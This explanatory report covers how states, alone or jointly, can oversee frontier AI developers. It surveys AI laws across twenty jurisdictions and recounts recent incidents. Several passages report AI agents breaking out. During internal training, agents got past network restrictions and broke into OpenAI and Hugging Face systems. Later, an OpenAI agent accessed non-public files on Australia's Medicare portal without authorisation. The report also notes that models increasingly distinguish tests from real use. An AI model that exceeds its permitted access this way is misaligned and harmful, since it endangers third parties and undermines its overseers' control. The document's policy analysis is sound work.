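# Multinational oversight of frontier AI developers where national regulators are weak

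## What does it take to oversee a frontier AI developer?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, translate a contract, answer a question in chemistry and operate a computer. Frontier developers are the few companies that build such models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Their models run in data centres in many countries, and people use them almost everywhere. To oversee a developer, a public authority has to find out what the company is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, and make the company change what it is doing if not.

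*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, explains why overseeing a frontier AI developer is hard. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed without intensive testing. Nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably behave as its developers intend, and users find ways around the refusals that developers build in. A model also costs far more to train than to use, so many more people could misuse one than could build one.

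*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds an institutional problem to these technical ones. Companies build the models and make the decisions. Outside evaluators may inspect and raise an alarm, but they cannot halt anything. Governments can, but only on their own territory, and nothing connects the three groups.

### From training data to daily use

Developers follow much the same sequence of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides this sequence into six stages. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for a licensing scheme, relies on the shared sequence to place a regulator's checkpoints.

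Overseeing a frontier AI developer starts with its training data. Developers and their contractors gather text, images and other material from across the internet, then filter out duplicates and harmful content. Outsiders see little of this, and regulators mostly get paperwork afterwards. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

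The next stage is pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These chips and the data centres that house them are known as "compute". Some developers own their compute and others rent it from cloud companies, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes as intermediaries for regulators. A cloud company could record how much compute each customer uses, check developers' statements against those records, and cut off customers who break the rules. This is the stage at which regulators have physical equipment to inspect, but they cannot tell from the number of chips what the finished model will be able to do.

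In post-training, the developer makes the raw model useful by training it further on selected examples, rewarding good answers, testing the result and repeating. This takes much less compute than pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a regulator who watches only the largest training runs misses a growing share of those gains.

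Testing is the best way for a regulator to assess a model before release, provided the developer gives it access. The regulator can require particular tests, repeat them, or delay a release until it has the results. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance in such tests does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

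The developer then combines the model with other components to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. A regulator can order a change to a filter without requiring anyone to retrain a model. Approving a model, however, leaves open most questions about the products that other companies build on it.

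Companies often use a system in-house before selling it, and outsiders see least at this stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from May to July 2026. During internal training and evaluation, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A regulator whose powers begin at release would have had no role in this incident. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers the testing stage. The Italian outlet Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission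 official as saying that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

Developers release models in one of two ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can later restrict, repair or withdraw the service. A regulator can also order it to do so. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

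After a model is released, it still needs computation to produce each answer, a process called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that four vendors already offer ways to confine this processing to chosen regions, so a government could require local processing today. Developers also keep updating their systems, so the product in use by autumn may differ somewhat from the one tested in spring. After release, the regulator's tools are incident reports and repeat tests.

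### One developer, three states

Larkspur, an invented company, has its headquarters in California, trains its model in a data centre in Malaysia, and sells access to banks and hospitals in Kenya. The United States is Larkspur's home state, Malaysia its compute host state, and Kenya a deployment state. This split is plausible because training doesn't need the constant exchange between users and a data centre that running an application smoothly does, as *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) points out. If Larkspur later rents servers in Nairobi to give its customers faster answers, Kenya becomes a compute host state too.

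The home state has the widest reach. It can order the company to hand over documents or halt a training run, wherever the chips are. Malaysia can inspect the building and demand records from whoever runs it, but may learn nothing about the model trained there. Kenya can forbid the sale or attach conditions to it, but by then Larkspur's staff in California have already made the decisions that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier statutes should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. That would bring in-house use under the law, but also favour the home state, because the company is there.

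These claims overlap. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, explain that a state may assert jurisdiction over what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there, and also over its own nationals and companies abroad. If an American cloud company runs the Malaysian data centre, the United States has a second basis for claiming jurisdiction over Larkspur's training run. They found American operators in 18% of the 775 data-centre projects they collected outside the United States, accounting for 48% of the investment value. They present this as an initial estimate, which uses investment value as a stand-in for computing power, stops in 2024, and identifies no operator for 36% of the value. Still, a foreign government may have as strong a claim to a local data centre as the government that paid for it. *Beyond Training* cites work that also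 considers the nationality of the company that supplied the chips.

Kenya's best legal argument is based on harm within its own territory. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggested that British law cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, and otherwise rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators. Any country where AI systems are deployed could write a similar clause into its law. Whether Larkspur would take the clause seriously depends on what that country could do to enforce it.

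### The five parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to oversee an activity, and it has five parts: legal authority, information, expertise, money and leverage over the firm.

Legal authority is the power to demand answers and to punish, and the EU has a good deal of it. The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. If the answers fall short, it can evaluate a model itself. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The article also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins, although a spokesperson confirmed only requests for information. Few other jurisdictions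 have comparable authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU, and found only 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law.

The information needed to oversee an AI developer comes from test results, internal risk assessments, incident logs, conversations with staff, and hands-on use of the model. Much of it exists only inside the company.

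Expertise means having people who can understand that material. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compared eight jurisdictions in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They write that agencies need staff who can test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to retire it. In their view, the necessary staff include engineers, lawyers, auditors and specialists in fields such as health.

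Oversight takes money to pay those people, who could earn more in industry, and to provide computers for running tests. The funding has to continue after the national strategy is launched. Japan's public ABCI 3.0 machine has 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips. That is a substantial resource for testing, but a frontier training run uses tens of thousands or more. Public hardware also doesn't help with testing a closed model unless the developer provides access.

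Leverage is what the company would lose by refusing oversight, such as customers, a data centre site or a supply of chips. It is the only requirement for oversight that a parliament cannot create by passing a law. A fine matters to a company that wants to keep selling in the country, but Larkspur would lose far less by leaving Kenya than by leaving Europe.

A state may also have capacity and decline to use it. In January 2025 the United States revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal action on AI safety. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Neither country lacks engineers or money, and the United States showed it could act in 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Training and equipment may help a government that has nobody able to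 read a test report, but they won't help one that has decided against regulating.

Wealth does not guarantee all five parts either. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, though Britain's AI Security Institute already had. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, but European regulators still depended on companies volunteering access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic then told the Commission that it needed US government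 permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners. A source told Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) that even then, neither ENISA nor the British institute got the newer Mythos 5.1. The AI Office had no enforcement powers for most of this period, so the episode is a poor test of what the AI Act can do, and it is unclear whether the new powers hastened the deal. The episode is better evidence about the other parts of capacity. Britain, which relies on existing sectoral regulators instead of a general AI statute, got early access with a respected team of testers but was left out when the next version was released.

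### Supervision and rule-making

A rule-maker writes requirements in advance, such as testing for certain dangers and reporting serious incidents, and later checks whether the company complied. A supervisor has continuous access to the company and can decide for itself how to act on what it learns. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes this model from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at all levels, look at new products before launch and require changes. For AI, Wills would start with a legal ban on training above a compute threshold unless the developer accepts supervision. The supervisor would receive regular reports, follow up on anything odd, sit in on meetings and, in serious cases, delay a launch or revoke a licence.

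Supervision is attractive because fixed rules go out of date quickly in this field and because a supervisor can see in-house use. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI made the same commitment, as Rosenbacke and colleagues record. These commitments cover the access that supervision needs, but each company still decides whether to delay or stop.

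Supervision requires more of a regulator than rule-making does. Kenya could copy a European reporting duty into its own law fairly quickly, but that would not give it staff who can tell when a company's answer is evasive. Supervisors work without a checklist, and the company staff they deal with are better paid and usually know more. Supervisors also hold secrets that hackers want. Wills also warns that they may become too deferential to the firms they watch, or use their discretion arbitrarily. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would permit supervision only where no other approach can do the job, where the goal outweighs the dangers of discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. Wills thinks frontier developers meet this test. A small agency with no access to the developer's offices probably could not meet the last condition.

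*From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight, perhaps with officials permanently in developers' offices, and moving towards detailed rules as good practice settles and regulators build up capacity. A weak regulator would find the opposite order easier, since simple rules need fewer people. But somebody still has to check that what the company reports is true, and that takes access and skill as well. This is the practical case for acting jointly, which states can do in several ways:

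- They can watch compute together, by requiring chip sellers and cloud companies to report large users to a shared register.
- They can send joint teams of inspectors into data centres or developers' offices.
- Their technical institutes can test a model together and give the results to governments that have no testers.
- Their authorities can warn one another of incidents and pass on what companies tell them, under agreed rules of confidentiality.
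- One regulator can rely on another's findings, through what Caputo and colleagues call mutual safety assurances.
- Better-equipped regulators can train and lend staff to weaker ones.
- A group of states can adopt the same market-access condition, so that a developer must meet it to sell a model in any of them.
- An international body can certify developers directly, or it can certify that each state's own oversight meets a common standard, which is known as jurisdictional certification.

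## What can national regulators do today about models built elsewhere?

A state acting alone has the most power over organisations in its territory that use a foreign model. Kenya's central bank can give instructions to a Kenyan bank that uses Larkspur's model to answer customers, but it has no authority over Larkspur. Few states have written laws that bind foreign developers.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Josephine Schwab and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. It covers the rules of places as different as Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the EU.

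### What the law requires in twenty jurisdictions

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere and excluding news reports and summaries. They kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that either defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or dealt with dangers particular to such systems, such as help with making biological weapons. From these they extracted 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model proposed the coding for most of the records, and a researcher checked each record against the original text. The researchers coded a document's legal status separately from the strength of its wording, and found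 that most of the 94 provisions worded as a "must" are not in binding law.

Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 confirmed absences, entering each one only after a complete search on that subject found nothing. An ordinary inventory of AI laws lists only what exists, so readers cannot distinguish a country with no duty to report incidents from one that nobody has checked. On incident reporting, the researchers found 78 absences and 27 provisions. South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, had no relevant provisions at all.

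Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing, but only six are in binding law, and only two of those require the company that built a model to test it. Those two are in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act. Yet the researchers write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The discrepancy may arise because the Korean act puts duties on "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. Korea's class of high-performance models is also narrow. A model must have taken at least 10^26 calculations to train, be state of the art and meet a severity test, whereas the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 calculations alone.

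No binding rule now in force outside the EU requires model providers to report serious AI incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes to them. Of the 136 testing provisions, 90 can be met through self-assessment by the organisation responsible. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority.

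National regulators have done better with companies they already supervised. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance asking licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not law, but an institution that ignores it risks its licence. Japan requires companies selling generative AI to the government to pass checks before release and after a major model update. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but according to an expert whom the researchers interviewed, chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

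A bank supervisor can act quickly and without a new statute, but its reporting rules cover only the kinds of events they were written for. Even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment. The rules also bind only the bank, not the outside developer of the model. Schwab and colleagues found four sectoral provisions, three in Singapore and one in Britain, that call for evaluation of the model itself, none of which is enforceable.

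Anton Leicht, whose work the survey discusses, argues that middle powers cannot realistically constrain frontier developers and should concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers already concentrate on domestic use.

### The bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile

Four of the jurisdictions have drafted laws that would apply to the developer, but none has passed. Kenya has a national AI strategy but no binding AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence Bill, dated February 2026, would require providers to assess risks, let a regulator accredit AI auditors, and create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. The government also promised in its strategy to create a channel for reporting incidents, but has not yet set one up.

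Nigeria's bill of November 2025 would also require providers to assess risks and would set up accreditation for auditors. It contains no prohibitions and no duty to report serious incidents. Brazil's bill, which has been before the legislature for more than three years, would require such reports but lets sectoral authorities set the deadline. Brazil has meanwhile adopted binding rules in narrower fields. For example, its courts must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Chile's bill of May 2024 would require both providers and deployers to test their systems. The two Chilean experts consulted for the survey expected it to go no further in its present form. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, and one of the experts recalled that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed it at the hearings.

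Three of these four states rank in the lower half of the survey by economic, diplomatic and technical weight, yet their drafts are among the most demanding in the sample. Wealthier states with larger AI industries have mostly chosen voluntary measures. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether regulation tends to be more ambitious where the AI industry is smaller, but say their data cannot settle the question. Passing Kenya's bill would not by itself give the commissioner the staff or leverage to enforce it.

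The survey has other limits. The researchers chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the percentages do not describe the world. They derived their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps make the EU's regime look the most complete. They studied only texts and left out conduct, defence and national security. Their Japanese interviewee said companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so counting binding laws probably understates Japan's control over them. The survey does not record whether any of the agencies has staff or a budget.

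### From written rules to working checks

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger group of 135 countries and measures whether governments have put their policies into effect. Researchers in each region collected more than 68,000 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025. Some 126 governments had made at least one commitment, but the average score was about 35 out of 100. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a policy was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. Only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies. Where a policy existed, binding instruments covered 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the North.

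The index covers workers' rights, skills and government use of AI as well as safety, and it does not assess companies or their models. This scope affects how a country looks, because a serious AI law can have little effect on frontier developers. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, praises Peru in a foreword for one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. Schwab and colleagues, who looked only for rules on general-purpose AI, found just a prohibition in Peruvian criminal law.

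Dhar thinks the rules are weak because these governments lack bargaining power, since they depend on technologies they cannot yet replace. He doubts that a lack of legal skill is the explanation. In another foreword, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme says these governments also lack money, infrastructure and the technical ability to evaluate systems. If Dhar is right, training courses for regulators will help less than their sponsors hope.

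Checks on AI systems already in use are rarer still. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Other researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Britain, by comparison, has 524 firms selling AI assurance of some kind.

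The few cases on record show that a local check needs the power to order an examination of the system. In Buenos Aires, civil-society groups went to court over a facial recognition system that the law allowed only for finding fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system was ruled unconstitutional. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International had no power to order an examination when it tried to audit a system that matches people's records across government databases. It could not get access and had to publish its method instead.

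Researchers in India needed no such power to test commercial face and speech recognition, because they used the interfaces that companies sell to customers. They found that services which did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. A Kenyan regulator could test Larkspur's model in a similar way, by buying access and asking it questions in Swahili. The regulator would learn how the product behaves for Kenyan users, but not what the company knows about its dangers or what an unreleased version can do.

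Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce because funding is lacking, and that auditors will appear once somebody pays for them. They say development banks and charities, which finance many of these systems, should make independent evaluation a condition of their money. The paper comes from Eticas, which carries out such audits and so has an interest in the conclusion. Its count of audits also leaves out those that clients never released, including two of Eticas's own. Even so, the proposal would give poor states a check that doesn't depend on their own budgets. It would work best for projects such as a hospital AI system funded by a development bank, but it wouldn't give anyone access to frontier developers, because they don't need the bank's money.

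### The Medicare breach

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government's response shows how much a well-equipped deployment state can find out for itself. On 23 November, Australia tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The sequence of events below is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which drew on those documents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

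- 18 June (already 19 June in Australia): An agent inside OpenAI, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server follow its instructions without a password and opened non-public files.
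- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: The agency confirmed the weakness, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles digital intelligence, and took the portal offline.
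- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public.
- 6 October: Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. The delay was more serious. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Australia then took nine more days to tell its own AI Safety Institute. A minister's adviser had to ask by text message whether Services Australia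 had contacted the institute, and was told it had not.

The Australian government might never have known about the intrusion without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon accepted this at the hearing. Albanese had already asked investigators to find out why government systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia also had no binding rule requiring a model's provider to report such an event. It is now considering one, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The rule's wording will matter, because a break-in that exposed some aggregate statistics would probably not count as a serious incident under the definition Schwab and colleagues used, which covers things like death, severe disruption of infrastructure and serious violations of rights.

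Public pressure changed OpenAI's behaviour. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify those affected at once, even with incomplete information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that OpenAI had told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. The practice is voluntary, so OpenAI could drop it, but the company said it would support a legal duty to disclose incidents.

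### What a poorer state could have done

Some of Australia's response cost little. Any government can publish an address for security warnings, assign someone to check it every day, and give that person the phone number of the head of the national cybersecurity team. It can take an old website offline while it investigates. It can also move public statistics off ageing servers before anything goes wrong, which Australia decided to do only afterwards.

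Checking OpenAI's account was more expensive. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre and penetration testers, who break into systems to find their weaknesses. Its staff went through the server logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI reported. A government without such people would have had to believe OpenAI or ask another country's cybersecurity agency for help. Getting that help is much easier with an agreement already in place, and keeping server logs in the meantime costs little.

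No deployment state could have carried out OpenAI's search for similar incidents. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using some 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of records. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Australia could question an executive about the search but could not repeat it, and a country with a smaller market might not have got an executive to answer questions.

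The tools that work on banks and government suppliers would not have helped either. The agent came from an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating abroad. Nobody in Australia had bought it, so there was no customer to regulate and no contract in which to put a reporting deadline. For harm of this kind, a deployment state depends heavily on what the home state requires.

### Oversight in the United States

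The newest federal arrangement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

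The one-page document sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed. The requirement about break-ins directly addresses what happened in Australia. But the accord does not name a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The companies will work out standards among themselves.

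The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", and its text allows for its measures to become law later. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. For a regulator in Nairobi or Canberra, the main weakness is that the outside auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, and a foreign government would have to ask the company for a copy.

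US state law is firmer. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state statute aimed at frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. A foreign regulator with no powers can at least read what the companies publish and compare it with what they tell local customers.

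A national regulator cannot count on US state laws staying as they are. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. xAI and the federal Justice Department had gone to court over the original act, and the legislature rewrote it before any ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

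The Trump administration has been trying to limit state AI laws for a year. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat federal rules as overriding conflicting state laws. Neither measure is an act of Congress, and the privacy centre disputes that the president or the commission has authority to override state law.

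In July, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers of models above the same threshold as California's. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Foreign regulators get most of their public information about American developers from rules of this sort. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not appeared.

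The politics have since moved in the states' favour. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may still move faster than Congress. The country's governors asked the federal government to oversee national and international risks and to leave states room to govern how people use AI (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). That division would give foreign governments one federal authority to deal with on frontier models, if Congress creates one. At the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. A Republican legislator in Utah plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in the year, which would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as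 States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

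## When does weak oversight in one state become a problem for others?

Weak oversight in one state becomes a problem for others when the harm can cross borders. A hospital in Nairobi that uses a badly tested AI system endangers its own patients. But if nobody checks the security of the data centre where Larkspur trains its model, a thief could copy the model and use it against people in countries that have never dealt with the company. Other states may want to help in both cases, but paying for better oversight of the data centre also protects their own people. A coalition with a limited budget has to know whether a gap in oversight threatens only local people or other countries as well.

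### Four reasons to act internationally

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, identify four factors that push states to handle an AI issue together:

- Cross-border externalities are effects on people outside the state where something happens. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia bore the consequences of a run inside an American company.
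- Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are laxer. Larkspur could train its next model in a neighbour of Malaysia that asks fewer questions.
- Uneven governance capacity means that some states cannot do the overseeing, even if they want to.
- Interoperability is the fit between different states' rules. If Kenya and Nigeria required different tests of the same model, Larkspur would have to pay for both or stay out of one market.

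They applied these factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international action in five: supervising companies that provide compute, tracing whether content came from an AI system, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and setting procedures for managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, training data origins, chip distribution, and bias reduction. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from the Centre for Future Generations, one of the co-publishers, recommends handling those four nationally, or at least with less international machinery.

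The low rating for bias makes sense because what counts as unfair treatment of a loan applicant depends on a country's laws and population, and Kenya loses little if Norway chooses a different test. The rating for chips is more surprising, since chips cross borders all the time. Perhaps a wider agreement would add less because a few exporting states already decide who may buy the most advanced chips.

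The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same four factors as problems that are harder to solve without coordination, but it also notes that coordinating states give up some sovereignty, that fewer of them try out different rules, and that negotiations between governments with different priorities can drag on. The weakness of some regulators is therefore not enough reason for a coalition. Weak oversight in one state becomes a problem for others when the harm can cross a border or the activity can move. Interoperability is a good reason to agree on common tests and reporting forms, but two strong regulators need those as much as a strong and a weak one do.

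### Three ways in which oversight adds up

A public good is something nobody can be shut out of and one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Protection from a dangerous AI model is close to being one. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides under the weakest-link rule, and as much as the largest provides under the best-shot rule.

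The economist Scott Barrett applied a similar division to relations between states, using examples described in Anomaly's 2009 review of *Why Cooperate?*. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link task, because the virus can spread again from a single country that fails to eliminate it. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of efforts, so it can succeed without Monaco or Montenegro, which emit very little. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot task, because one country with a working missile system would protect everyone.

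The rule also affects a state's incentive to leave the work to others. If three states do their part against polio and a fourth does not, all four remain exposed, so the fourth gains little by shirking. If one country is already building an asteroid defence, a second can save its money and still be safe. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

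An invented example shows how much this matters for a coalition's budget. Four states each host 100 dangerous training runs a year, and each has an oversight score, the share of those runs its regulator would catch and stop. The scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the coalition can afford to raise the lowest to 0.5.

| | Caught before | Caught after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run stays in its own state | 270 of 400 | 300 of 400 | 30 |
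| Every run can move to the laxest state | 80 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 120 |

The same spending does four times as much good when the runs can move, because all 400 go to the weakest regulator. Improving the best regulator from 0.9 to 1.0 would catch ten more runs if they cannot move and none if they can.

The contrast is sharper for a small state. Suppose the fourth state hosts only ten runs of its own while the others still host 100 each. Raising its score catches three more runs if none can move, 12 more if one in ten can leave the other states, and 93 more if all can. So outsiders who care only about their own safety should pay for a small state's regulator mainly when runs can move there.

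They should also consider keeping dangerous activity out of the weak state altogether, for example by denying that state chips. In the original example, mobile runs would then have to go to a state with a score of 0.8, where regulators would catch 320 of the 400, compared with 200 if the coalition raised the weak regulator's score to 0.5. But this would also shut out every harmless project in the weak state, a loss the example doesn't include.

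Under the best-shot rule, the weak state hardly matters. Suppose the scores are instead each state's chance of finding a given flaw in one model that all four test. If the others rely on the best tester, raising the weak state's score from 0.2 to 0.5 adds nothing. If the four teams work independently and pool their results, the chance that at least one finds the flaw rises from 99.7% to 99.8%.

### Which AI activities fit each rule

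Protecting model weights from theft is a weakest-link task. If Larkspur keeps copies in four data centres, a thief only needs to break into the worst-guarded one. Open-weight release works in much the same way among states with capable developers, since a model that one of them allows onto the internet is available in all of them. Training runs fit the weakest-link rule if the law applies where the chips are and a company can easily rent chips elsewhere.

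Hospitals, banks, schools and police forces mostly use AI where their patients, customers, pupils and suspects are, so a hospital in Nairobi will not move to Kampala to avoid an audit. Better oversight of these uses in Kenya helps roughly in proportion to the number of people it covers, and most of the benefit stays there. Incident reporting also depends on the sum of states' efforts, but its benefits spread further because each state's reports add to what the others know.

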